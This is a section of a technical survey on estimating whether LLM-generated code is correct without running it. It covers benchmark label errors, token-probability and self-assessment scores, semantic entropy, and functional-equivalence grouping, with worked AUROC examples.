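Agarwal, Pei and colleagues (2024) chose the labels for their CodeMirage dataset before the programs were written. They told GPT-3.5 what kind of fault to include in each of 1,137 solutions to HumanEval and MBPP problems, such as a logical error, a security weakness or dead code, which is code that never runs or has no effect. A program with dead code may still pass every test. Flagging such a program counts as correct on CodeMirage but would count as a false alarm on HumanEval with test-based labels.

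### What wrong labels do to the score

If labelling mistakes are independent of the detector's scores, we can calculate their effect on AUROC. Let $a$ be the share of programs labelled wrong that are really correct, and $b$ the share of programs labelled correct that are really wrong. Let $A$ be the AUROC we would measure with perfect labels.

Each pair that AUROC compares has one program from each labelled group, so there are four possibilities:

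| Labelled wrong, really | Labelled correct, really | How often | Chance that the first has the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | correct | $(1-a)(1-b)$ | $A$ |
| wrong | wrong | $(1-a)b$ | 0.5 |
| correct | correct | $a(1-b)$ | 0.5 |
| correct | wrong | $ab$ | $1-A$ |

In the second and third rows, both programs are really of the same kind, so the order of their scores is a coin toss. In the last row both labels are wrong, and a good detector will usually rank the pair the "wrong" way round. If we multiply the last two columns and add up the rows, we get

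$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1-a-b)(A-0.5)$$

With $a = b = 0.1$, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.74. Label errors of this kind pull every detector's AUROC towards 0.5. They don't change which of two detectors is better, but they shrink the difference between their scores, which makes that difference harder to detect on a small test set.

We put the error shares from the studies above into the formula. For the first row below, we treat the extended tests as the truth and assume that every program that failed the original tests was wrong. The other two rows are about lines rather than whole programs.

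| Source of the labels | $a$ | $b$ | A true AUROC of 0.80 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval tests, GPT-4 programs | 0 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| `diff`, line labels | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2, line labels | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.79 |

The shares $a$ and $b$ depend on the model as well as on the judge, and the same judge lowers a detector's measured score more when the model writes better code. For example, a judge might mislabel 5% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones. If half of a model's programs are wrong, then $a$ and $b$ are both 0.05, and a detector with a true score of 0.80 scores 0.77. If only 10 programs in 100 are wrong, the judge labels 9.5 of them as wrong on average, but also 4.5 of the 90 correct programs. Almost a third of the programs labelled wrong are then correct, and the same detector scores 0.70.

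For Llama-3.3-70B on HumanEval, the effect could be much larger. If the judge rejected the 13 programs in the smaller group and only 4 of them were wrong, $a$ would be 0.69 and a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.59. This is a guess about the labels, but a low score on this dataset may be due more to the judge's errors than to the detector's.

The formula no longer holds if the label errors are related to the detector's scores, and with code they may well be. Some detectors sample several programs and measure how similar their text is. An unusual but correct solution will look different from the other samples, so such a detector gives it a high risk score. It will also look different from the reference solution, so a careless judge may mark it as wrong. The high risk score is then counted as right even though the program is correct, and the detector's AUROC can come out too high.

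Something similar may have happened with the line labels. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained detectors on hidden states and other internal signals from DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. They scored the detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing gives a score about equal to the share of faulty lines. With labels from `diff`, their best-known combination of signals scored 0.606. When GPT-5.2 supplied the labels for both training and testing, the same combination scored 0.499. We would expect cleaner labels to help, based on the formula, though it is for AUROC. The smaller share of faulty lines may explain part of the drop. The detector may also have learned to predict the mistakes `diff` makes, such as marking a line because of an unusual variable name.

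Their analysis of individual errors partly supports this. On HumanEval, the detector often raised false alarms on `if` lines, and the researchers note that the training labels had often wrongly marked such lines as hallucinated. The trained detectors still scored higher than the untrained ones with either set of labels, so the choice of labels affected the scores much more than the ranking.

Anyone who tests a detector on HumanEval or MBPP can check how serious the problem is, because the tests are available. They can run the programs that a judge has already labelled, preferably on the extended tests, and estimate $a$ and $b$ by counting how often the judge and the tests disagree. They can also compare the detector's scores for mislabelled and correctly labelled programs to see whether the formula applies.

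## Scoring one program from token probabilities and self-assessment

The detectors that require the least computation need only one program. Token-probability scores take almost no extra computation if the service returns the probabilities, and asking the model to assess its own program takes one more call. Bouchard and colleagues conclude that some token-probability methods "generalize effectively without modification" to code. Their own Python results mostly support this, but results on MBPP mostly don't.

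### Three scores from token probabilities

Suppose a program has $L$ tokens and the model gave token $j$ the probability $p_j$. The probability of the whole program is the product of the $p_j$. This product shrinks with every token, so a long correct program can easily have a lower probability than a short wrong one.

Long outputs also make the numbers awkward to handle. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) works with programs of about 200 tokens, whereas earlier studies of question answering often dealt with one-word answers. For one task, counting the passengers over 60 in a list of coded strings, three correct programs from GPT-3.5 have log-probabilities of −585, −582 and −624. Three wrong programs from CodeGen, an older code model, have −443, −850 and −918. The highest of the six belongs to a wrong program, and the lowest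 two correspond to probabilities so small that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds them to zero. The example compares two models, so it doesn't show how well the total ranks programs from a single model.

The usual remedy is to take the $L$-th root, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. This is the length-normalized sequence probability:

$$\text{LNSP} = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{L} p_j\right)^{1/L}$$

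In practice, one averages the logarithms of the $p_j$ and exponentiates the result, which avoids the tiny numbers. Perplexity is 1 divided by this score, so the two rank programs identically and have the same AUROC.

The minimum token probability uses only the least likely token:

$$\text{MTP} = \min_j\, p_j$$

Both scores look only at the tokens the model chose. Top-$K$ token entropy also takes the alternatives into account. At each position, one takes the $K$ most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1, and computes the entropy:

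$$\text{TE@}K(t_j) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_{j,k}\log q_{j,k}$$

Here $q_{j,k}$ is the rescaled probability of the $k$-th candidate at position $j$. The sum stops at $K$ because commercial services return probabilities for only a few candidates. Bouchard and colleagues turn the entropy into a confidence score called token negentropy, $1 - \text{TE@}K/\log K$, which is 1 if the model is certain and 0 if it spreads its probability evenly over the $K$ candidates. They score a whole program by the average or the minimum of token negentropy over all positions.

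Suppose the five most probable candidates have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. The entropy is 1.31 out of a maximum of 1.61, and the token negentropy is 0.19.

### What an average hides

Token fragility is a problem for the geometric mean, as it is for average entropy, but not for the minimum. Consider three programs of 51 tokens each:

| Token probabilities | Geometric mean | Minimum |
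|---|---|---|
| All 51 at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 50 at 0.99, one at 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| All 51 at 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The second program has one very doubtful token, but its geometric mean is only slightly below the first program's and equal to the third's, which has no doubtful token.

The minimum token probability tends to fall as programs get longer. Suppose one token in a hundred has a probability below 0.40 for a harmless reason, such as a choice between a loop and a formula that would both work. A 50-token program then has a 39% chance of containing at least one such token, and a 200-token program has an 87% chance. A detector based on the minimum will therefore flag many long programs, whether or not they are wrong.

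### Asking the model about its own program

P(True) was introduced in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues. The procedure has three steps:

1. Put the task and the finished program into a new prompt, with the program labelled as a proposed answer.
2. Ask whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False.
3. Read the probability the model assigns to option (A) as its next output, and use this as the confidence score.

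The model doesn't have to write anything in the last step, but the service must return token probabilities. Bouchard and colleagues use the probability of the word "True" instead of the probability of a lettered option.

P(True) has one clear advantage over the scores above, because the model evaluates the complete program. A model that generated `short_range` with high confidence might still detect the missing `+ 1` when evaluating it. The model is less likely to reject `first_n`, because if it misinterpreted the task when generating the program, it may well do so again when evaluating it.

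In Bouchard and colleagues' version of verbalized confidence, the model picks one of six levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and a script maps the answer to a number between 0 and 1.

With only six levels, many programs get the same score, which can lower the AUROC. Suppose a model rates 90% of its correct programs and 70% of its wrong ones "Almost certain", and puts the rest one level lower. The lower level then contains 10% of the correct programs and 30% of the wrong ones, but the AUROC is only 0.60 because most pairs of a correct and a wrong program are tied.

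### The first trial on HumanEval

Kadavath and colleagues tried P(True) on HumanEval in 2022, along with trivia, arithmetic and other tasks. Programs from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, were correct much more often when P(True) was above 0.5 than they were overall. But unless the prompt contained examples, the raw values were mostly close to 0.5 whether or not the answer was right. So P(True) could help rank programs, but a user couldn't treat the raw value as the probability that a program was correct.

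The prompt was the first one they tried. Its six examples were about trivia, arithmetic and filling in blanks, and none contained code. They also tested showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them. This helped a lot with short answers but less with programs and written-out mathematics. A model can easily tell that three of five names match, but it would have to work through five programs to tell whether they do the same thing.

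The paper also tests token probabilities on HumanEval. The model wrote one program per problem, always choosing the most likely token, and each program was scored by its average negative log-probability, which amounts to perplexity. The model also did poorly over repeated attempts on all the problems with a high average. This task differs slightly from detecting a wrong program, because the paper counts a problem as solved if a batch of ten programs has a better than even chance of containing a correct one, so the program being scored can be wrong even when the problem counts as solved.

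Their results also suggest that entropy may predict correctness less well for newer models. They estimated the entropy of a model's answers by sampling 200 answers per problem and averaging the total negative log-probability of each. On HumanEval, this score became a worse predictor as the models got larger. The larger models solved harder problems and often found several different correct solutions, which raised the entropy just as uncertainty about the right answer would. Single-program scores have the same problem when a model can solve a task with either a loop or a formula.

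The paper is now mostly of historical interest. It gives its HumanEval results largely as charts and studies models that had not yet been fine-tuned into assistants. Its authors warn that some of their methods may not work as well after fine-tuning.

### Python, Java and SQL

Bouchard and colleagues provide much larger and more recent tests. They used five commercial models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and the Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite versions of Gemini-2.5. Each model wrote programs for 1,711 problems:

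| Benchmark | Problems | How a program counts as correct | Share correct, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (Python) | 1,055 | Passes all tests | 51–91% |
| MultiPL-E (Java) | 386 | Passes all tests | 48–57% |
| LiveSQLBench (SQL) | 270 | Output matches that of a reference query | 21–45% |

The token-probability and self-assessment methods scored one program per problem, which the model wrote by always choosing the most likely token. The model also sampled ten more programs per problem for the methods that compare several programs, and those methods did better overall.

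The study does not include HumanEval or MBPP in their original Python form. The closest match is the Java problems, which are translations of MBPP tasks.

These are the lowest and highest AUROCs over the five models for the methods that score a single program:

| Method | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized sequence probability | 0.58–0.76 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.53–0.68 |
| Average token negentropy | 0.58–0.78 | 0.54–0.64 | 0.53–0.69 |
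| Minimum token probability | 0.71–0.78 | 0.60–0.71 | 0.60–0.68 |
| Minimum token negentropy | 0.77–0.80 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.62–0.71 |
| P(True) | 0.75–0.83 | 0.53–0.69 | 0.65–0.82 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.60–0.80 | 0.55–0.62 | 0.54–0.74 |

The claim that some scores transfer without modification is well supported on LiveCodeBench. Minimum token negentropy stays close to 0.8 for all five models, although the models differ greatly in how often their code is correct.

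The averages are much less reliable. On Python programs from Gemini-2.5-Pro, length-normalized sequence probability has an AUROC of 0.58 and minimum token probability has 0.76, as we would expect if averaging hides a fragile token. But for GPT-4o, the average does slightly better than the minimum, at 0.73 versus 0.71. The fragile-token argument therefore fits the results for some models much better than for others.

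The paper recommends minimum token negentropy to users who can generate only one program. It is the best token-probability score in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and language. But P(True) beats it in 9 of the 15 and ties in one, so a user who can make a second call should try both. The argument for minimum token negentropy is that it never falls below 0.62, while P(True) drops to 0.53 for Gemini-2.5-Flash on Java. With 386 problems, the margin of error is about 0.06 either way, so a result of 0.53 could easily be no better than guessing.

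Self-assessment also varies in ways that are hard to predict. Verbalized confidence from Gemini-2.5-Flash scores 0.80 on Python and 0.54 on SQL, while the smaller Flash-Lite scores 0.60 on Python and 0.74 on SQL. A good result in one language is therefore little reason to trust the same model's self-assessment in another.

### Why the Java scores are low

All the methods do worse on Java than on Python. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that Java's boilerplate, such as class declarations and type annotations, makes the programs less varied and leaves less signal. Boilerplate would dilute a score averaged over tokens, but it should hardly affect a minimum, and minimum token negentropy also fell, from 0.77–0.80 on Python to 0.63–0.67 on Java.

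The problems themselves may be more to blame. Gemini-2.5-Pro solved 91% of the LiveCodeBench problems, many of which come from programming contests, but only 53% of the Java versions of tasks meant for entry-level programmers. GPT-4o-mini, which is far weaker on LiveCodeBench, solved 56% of the Java tasks. If those tasks were simply difficult, Gemini-2.5-Pro should have solved many more of them than GPT-4o-mini did.

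A more likely explanation is that many of the tasks are ambiguous or have tests that expect something the prompt doesn't mention. Some of MBPP's descriptions are already vague, and translation into another language may have added new problems. A model can then write a sensible program with high confidence and still fail. A score based on the model's uncertainty can do little to detect such failures unless the unclear task makes the model less confident.

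### HumanEval and MBPP

*Look Before You Leap* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2023), an exploratory study since extended to models such as GPT-4o, tests token-probability scores on HumanEval and MBPP in Python. A program counts as correct if it runs and passes all the tests. One of the scores is the largest negative log-probability of any token, which ranks programs in the same way as the minimum token probability. Another is the average negative log-probability, which corresponds to the length-normalized score. The AUROCs were:

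| Model | HumanEval, least likely token | HumanEval, average | MBPP, least likely token | MBPP, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| StarCoder2 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Code Llama | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
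| Mean | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

On HumanEval, the probability of the least likely token is moderately useful for three of the four open models (the first four in the table). On MBPP, the same score is close to guessing for those three, and the average over all tokens is worse than guessing for all four.

CodeQwen1.5 shows why an AUROC below 0.5 is a problem. Its AUROC of 0.36 on MBPP means that wrong programs tended to have more probable tokens than correct ones. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.64. But the model's AUROC on HumanEval is above 0.5, so a user who reversed the score after testing on MBPP would do worse than chance on HumanEval.

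The most striking score in the table, 0.91 for GPT-4o mini, is based on very few programs. Huang and colleagues ran some models on samples of 40 HumanEval and 125 MBPP tasks to save time, but the paper is inconsistent about which ones. Every HumanEval AUROC reported for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini matches a whole or half number of pairs out of 175, which shows that both models were run on the 40-task sample, with 5 programs of one kind and 35 of the other. For models this good, the 5 must be the incorrect programs. If just one of those moved from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the AUROC would fall by 0.2, so neither the 0.91 for GPT-4o mini nor the 0.58 for GPT-4o should be given much weight.

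Huang and colleagues are more positive about these scores than the table suggests, because single-program scores came first in 3 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark on code, compared with 1 of 32 on ordinary language. They argue that code leaves less freedom in wording, so the probabilities reflect uncertainty about content more than about phrasing. But coming first only means beating the other methods they tried. Two of the three wins were on HumanEval, with scores of 0.75, and the third was the doubtful 0.91.

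Average entropy also did little better than chance on both benchmarks in *Code Is More Than Text*. The paper tested newer and larger models, so the poor results for averages aren't limited to the older ones.

### Scores for single lines

A token-probability score could also help locate the faulty line in a program. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on their line-labelled programs from DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, scoring each line separately. The AUROC was 0.58 for the line's total log-probability, 0.52 for perplexity and 0.55 for the highest token entropy. Assigning random scores to the lines gave 0.47 on the same data, where 0.5 is expected, so chance alone can shift the result by at least 0.03.

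If the mistakes in the `diff` labels were independent of the scores, perfect labels would give about 0.62, 0.53 and 0.58, which are still weak.

A better formula for combining token probabilities probably wouldn't help much either. The researchers trained a detector on token probabilities alone, and it reached only 0.57, while the same design trained on hidden states reached 0.84. For finding faulty lines, at least, the problem seems to be the probabilities themselves and not only how the scores combine them.

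Asking models to find their own faulty lines didn't work well either. Some answers came in a format the script couldn't read, and sometimes the model refused to answer. When the researchers asked the 33-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder to reason step by step first, it did far worse than random guessing. Anyone using self-assessment with an open model should therefore check how many replies are usable before looking at the AUROC.

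### Wrong programs or hard problems?

These scores do well on LiveCodeBench but badly on MBPP, even though both consist of Python problems. The studies used different models, but the range of difficulty may matter more. LiveCodeBench runs from easy exercises to hard contest problems, and models fail mostly on the hard ones, so a score that only measures how hard a problem is would get a good AUROC there. MBPP tasks are nearly all easy, so a detector has to distinguish correct from incorrect programs on problems of similar difficulty.

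Difficulty could affect the scores partly through program length. Kadavath and colleagues averaged over tokens because harder HumanEval problems need longer answers, which would have distorted a total. The minimum token probability still depends partly on length, so some of its success on LiveCodeBench may come from flagging long programs. Bouchard and colleagues do not report an AUROC for length alone, which would show whether this is so.

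Anyone with labelled programs can check this by ranking them by number of tokens and computing the AUROC. If length does as well as the minimum token probability, the detector may be measuring little more than how hard the problem was. That can still help a user decide which programs to review first, but it doesn't help them choose between two solutions to the same problem.

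## Comparing several programs without running them

A score computed from a single program can't show whether the model would write something different on another attempt. Sample-consistency methods give the model the same prompt several times and check whether its answers agree. If it names Canberra as the capital of Australia ten times out of ten, the answer is more likely to be right than if it sometimes names Sydney. The same idea should work for code, but a detector needs a way to decide whether two programs agree. Methods built for question answering judge agreement by comparing the wording or meaning of sentences.

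### Semantic entropy on questions

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to separate uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about its phrasing. The method has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, typically ten.
2. Put the question in front of each answer and give two of them to an NLI model, which classifies whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Then swap the two and ask again.
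3. Put the two answers in the same group if each entails the other.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups.

The NLI model was DeBERTa-large, which other researchers had trained on pairs of English sentences. It needs the question as input because "Paris" alone is not a claim. The entailment has to hold in both directions because a specific answer entails a vaguer one. For example, "It launched on 1 October 1998" entails "It launched in 1998", but not the reverse.

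If $P(C)$ is the total probability of the answers in group $C$, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_C P(C)\ln P(C)$$

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. As three separate answers, they have an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two, which mean the same thing, leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.33. If the second answer were "Rome", the entropy would stay at 0.94.

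On TriviaQA, the ten answers fell into 3.89 groups on average when the model got the question wrong and 1.89 when it got it right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83. Counting the groups gave 0.79, so most of the method's performance comes from the grouping. Kuhn and colleagues checked the grouping by hand on 300 TriviaQA samples and found that DeBERTa was right 92.7% of the time. On another question-answering dataset, they made the sampling so random that many answers were nonsense, and its accuracy fell to 61%, so the grouping is reliable only on the kind of text DeBERTa can handle.

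A simpler version sets $P(C)$ to the share of sampled answers in each group, so it needs no token probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) found that this works about as well in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Over 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping.

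Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. It can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, such as a misconception from its training data. Likewise, if every program the model samples for the even-numbers task behaves like `first_n`, the semantic entropy will be zero even though they are all wrong.

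### Checking one sentence at a time

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, dealt with longer texts, which can be partly true and partly false. Their method scores each sentence of a passage separately. The model writes the passage and then 20 more samples from the same prompt. In one version, DeBERTa compares sentence $r_i$ with each sample $S^n$, and the risk score is the average probability of a contradiction:

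$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(\text{contradict} \mid r_i, S^n)$$

Another version asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence. Of the remaining three, one compares word embeddings, one looks for rare words, and one turns the passage into a multiple-choice quiz and checks whether the samples lead to the same answers.

Manakul and colleagues tested all five on 238 encyclopedia-style passages that GPT-3 wrote, mostly about people. Of the 1,908 sentences, 73% contained an error, so random guessing would give an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.73. The DeBERTa version scored 0.925 and the language-model version 0.934. The best score from GPT-3's own token probabilities was 0.875.

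A program has no sentences, so a user would have to compare some other unit. Lines are the obvious choice, but a line of code seldom means much by itself. For example, the line `total = 0` in `loop` neither supports nor contradicts anything in `closed_form`, although both programs are correct.

The rare-word version flags a sentence if one of its words seldom appears in the other samples, so it can't detect a mistake that consists only of missing tokens. `short_range` is wrong because it lacks a `+ 1`. If a few samples contained the correct line `return sum(range(0, n + 1, 2))`, the detector would miss the error, because that line includes every token in the body of `short_range`.

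### Measuring how similar programs look

Some methods ignore meaning and measure how much the samples resemble each other. The strictest is exact match, the share of samples identical to the original output. It suits one-word answers but is nearly useless for programs, since a different variable name breaks the match.

Rouge-L is less strict. It finds the longest sequence of tokens that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the average length of the two texts. Kuhn and colleagues averaged it over all pairs of answers as a baseline. The body of `short_range` has 12 tokens, and all of them appear in order in the 14-token correct line above, so the similarity is 2 × 12 / (12 + 14), or 0.92. The correct line and the body of `closed_form` have 14 tokens each but share only 7 in order, which gives 0.50. Rouge-L therefore gives a wrong program and a correct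 one a much higher similarity here than two correct ones.

Embedding similarity uses a model to turn each program into a vector, then measures the cosine of the angle between two programs' vectors. The programs count as similar if their vectors point in nearly the same direction. The result depends on what the embedding model learned, so programs with the same behaviour may not have similar vectors.

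CodeBLEU was made for code. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, wanted a better way to compare a generated program with a reference solution, and combined four measures:

$$\text{CodeBLEU} = \alpha\,\text{BLEU} + \beta\,\text{BLEU}_{\text{weight}} + \gamma\,\text{Match}_{\text{ast}} + \delta\,\text{Match}_{\text{df}}$$

CodeBLEU compares two programs using a weighted sum of four terms. The first is BLEU, which measures the overlap of short token sequences. The second is similar but gives keywords such as `return` five times the weight of other tokens. The third compares the programs' syntax trees, ignoring names. The fourth compares data flow, which records the variables that each value comes from. Each term has a weight of 0.25 in the CodeBLEU paper's worked examples.

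Ren and colleagues give the example of a function that should compute an average but ends in `return x` instead of `return y`. Its BLEU score is 95 out of 100 and its syntax tree matches perfectly, so only the data flow reveals the error. Comparing data flow wouldn't help with `short_range`, because the function and its corrected version each use a single variable, `n`, and compute the result from it.

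| Method | Two outputs agree if |
|---|---|
| Exact match | their text is identical |
| Rouge-L | they share a long sequence of tokens |
| Embedding similarity | their vectors point in similar directions |
| CodeBLEU | their tokens, syntax and data flow overlap |
| SelfCheckGPT with DeBERTa | one doesn't contradict a sentence in the other |
| Semantic entropy | each entails the other |

These similarity measures are better detectors than the examples suggest. On the Python problems in LiveCodeBench, Bouchard and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.81 for CodeBLEU and 0.72 to 0.80 for embedding similarity. A detector can misjudge some pairs of programs and still work if the samples vary more on problems the model gets wrong, as they apparently do.

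### Why the entailment test fails on code

Entailment is a relation between claims, which are statements that can be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital of France." A function definition isn't a claim, so it isn't clear what it would mean for one function to entail another. DeBERTa still assigns one of its three labels to any pair of functions it is given.

In the experiments by Bouchard and colleagues, the comparison method nearly always treated the programs as equivalent. For more than 80% of the Python and SQL problems, it put the original program and all ten samples in one group. The share was slightly lower for Java. When all the programs are in one group, the entropy is zero whether the code is right or wrong.

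Two scores based on these groups were tested: semantic entropy and a simpler count of the groups. Apart from one exception on Python, both did about as well as guessing, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.53 on Python, 0.48 and 0.56 on Java, and 0.47 and 0.58 on SQL.

Ties alone don't explain such low scores. GPT-4o-mini got 49 out of every 100 Python problems wrong. Suppose 80 problems have a single group, and the 20 with several groups are all among the 49 it got wrong. The detector then ranks 20 of the wrong programs above every correct one and ties the other 29 with the correct ones, for an AUROC of 20/49 + 0.5 × 29/49, or 0.70. The real figure was much lower, so either far fewer than 20 problems had several groups, or having several groups had little to do with being wrong.

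The exception was Gemini-2.5-Pro on Python, with an AUROC of 0.74. Bouchard and colleagues don't explain it, but part of the reason may be that the model got only 9% of problems wrong. If DeBERTa split the samples into more than one group for about half of those problems and almost none of the others, the AUROC would be close to 0.74 even though more than 95% of all problems had a single group.

*Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025) had already described DeBERTa's groupings of code as inconsistent and suggested that it may respond to shared variable names or similar syntax. That would also explain the single groups, because programs for the same task usually have a lot of both.

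DeBERTa's output is still of some use. The non-contradiction probability, which Bouchard and Chauhan had already used on questions, skips the grouping. It takes the probability of a contradiction between the original output and each sample, averages it over both directions, subtracts it from 1, and averages the results over the samples. This score reached 0.70 to 0.71 on Python and 0.67 to 0.79 on SQL.

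The difference arises because grouping keeps only the label for each pair of programs and discards the probabilities. If DeBERTa gives one pair a 2% chance of contradiction and another 20%, it may label both as entailment. Each pair then forms a single group, but the average non-contradiction probability still ranks the second pair as more suspicious. So Bouchard and colleagues' claim that NLI models "cannot distinguish functionally different code" is a little too strong. But CodeBLEU and embedding similarity both did better on Python, and the non-contradiction probability may measure little more than how alike the programs look.

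### Asking whether two programs do the same thing

Bouchard and colleagues replaced DeBERTa with the language model Gemini-2.5-Flash, and entailment with functional equivalence. They give the model two programs and ask whether both would produce the same outputs for the same inputs. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* notes that no procedure can answer this correctly for every pair of programs. The model's judgment is therefore only an approximation.

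The prompt contains the two programs but not the task, so it doesn't state that n can't be negative. `loop` and `closed_form` give the same result for every n the task allows, but for n = −4, `loop` returns 0 and `closed_form` returns 2. A judge given only this prompt could reasonably call them different.

Another line in the prompt makes this less likely by telling the judge to accept "minor variations in edge case handling". This helps when the edge case is irrelevant but can hurt otherwise. For example, the judge may group a function that crashes on an empty list with the correct programs, even if that crash makes it fail the benchmark's tests.

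The grouping is greedy, meaning that each program joins the first group that fits:

1. The program under evaluation starts the first group and represents it.
2. The judge compares the next sample with the representative of each existing group.
3. If the judge finds a match, the sample joins that group. Otherwise it starts a new group and represents it.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until every sample has a group.

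Kuhn and colleagues used essentially the same procedure and warned that the order could matter. A judge might find A equivalent to B, and B to C, but not A to C. B's group then depends on which program came first. Bouchard and colleagues shuffled the samples ten times on sets of 100 problems, and the AUROC typically varied by 2 to 4 points out of 100. Some of that variation comes from the judge giving different answers to the same question.

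They computed three scores from the judge's answers. The functional equivalence rate is the share of samples equivalent to the program under evaluation. Functional entropy is semantic entropy with the new groups. Functional sets confidence depends only on the number of groups. With $m$ samples besides the original program, they turn the entropy into a confidence score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_C P(C)\ln P(C)}{\ln(m+1)}$$

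### The calculation for the even-numbers task

Suppose a model writes 11 programs for the even-numbers task, no two with the same text. Six are correct and behave like `loop`, three behave like `short_range`, and two like `first_n`. The groups have probabilities of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, so the entropy is

$$\tfrac{6}{11}\ln\tfrac{11}{6} + \tfrac{3}{11}\ln\tfrac{11}{3} + \tfrac{2}{11}\ln\tfrac{11}{2} = 0.331 + 0.354 + 0.310 = 0.995$$

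The largest possible entropy for 11 programs is ln 11, or 2.398. Dividing gives 0.415, so the confidence is 0.585. Other ways of grouping the same programs give very different results:

| How the 11 programs are grouped | Group sizes | Entropy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model finds them all equivalent | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Judge confuses `short_range` with correct code | 9, 2 | 0.474 | 0.802 |
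| By actual behaviour | 6, 3, 2 | 0.995 | 0.585 |
| Judge separates two formulas from four loops | 4, 3, 2, 2 | 1.342 | 0.440 |
| Exact text match | eleven groups of 1 | 2.398 | 0 |

Neither exact match nor the NLI model helps to rank programs. The confidence will be close to 0 with exact match on almost any task that has several possible solutions, and close to 1 with the NLI model on almost any task.

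The confidence of 0.585 applies to all 11 programs, including the five wrong ones. Functional entropy measures how much the model's output varies on a task, so it can't help a user choose between two solutions to that task. Functional sets confidence has the same limit and is 0.8 for all of them. The functional equivalence rate, however, differs between programs. It is 0.5 for a correct one, since 5 of the other 10 are equivalent to it, and 0.1 for one of the two that behave like `first_n`. If most of the samples had contained that mistake, the rate would have been higher for the wrong programs than for the correct ones.

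### Results on code

These are the lowest and highest AUROCs over the five models that Bouchard and colleagues tested:

| Method | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy and group count with DeBERTa | 0.50–0.53, once 0.74 | 0.48–0.56 | 0.47–0.58 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.72–0.80 | 0.61–0.65 | 0.67–0.73 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.74–0.81 | 0.66–0.69 | not supported |
| Functional equivalence rate | 0.83–0.87 | 0.62–0.69 | 0.66–0.78 |
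| Functional entropy | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |
| Functional sets confidence | 0.83–0.86 | 0.62–0.70 | 0.68–0.84 |

On Python, changing the judge turns a method that hardly works into the best one in the study. The three functional scores are nearly identical there, so the choice of formula matters much less than how the programs are grouped.

A functional score came first in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language. This count somewhat favors the functional scores, since it uses the best of three related scores each time. Functional entropy alone beat every token-probability, similarity and self-assessment method in 9 combinations and tied in one. P(True) came first in two of the other four combinations, CodeBLEU in one and the minimum token probability in one.

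Weighting the groups by token probabilities, as the original version of semantic entropy does, usually made detection worse. For Python programs from GPT-4o-mini, it lowered the AUROC of functional entropy from 0.86 to 0.79. Someone adapting an existing detector can therefore start with the version that only counts the programs in each group.

The advantage is much smaller on Java. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, CodeBLEU scored 0.69 while the functional methods stayed below 0.63. Java's boilerplate shouldn't hide differences from a judge that compares behaviour, so unclear task descriptions again seem the better explanation. If a description leaves out something that the tests require, all the samples may behave in the same sensible way and still fail.

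### How often the judge is wrong

Bouchard and colleagues checked the judge by running the programs on 444 of the LiveCodeBench problems, for the strongest and the weakest of the five models. They looked at groups of at least two programs and left out programs that crashed. For both models, 96.1% of the groups contained only programs with identical outputs on the test inputs. Counting crashes as outputs lowered this to 94.7% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 93.5% for GPT-4o-mini. The true figures may be a bit lower, since two programs can agree on every test and differ on other inputs.

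The judge more often made the opposite mistake and separated programs that gave identical outputs. This affected 10.3% of the programs from Gemini-2.5-Pro and 17.9% of those from GPT-4o-mini. Some of these separations may have been right, again because the tests don't cover every input.

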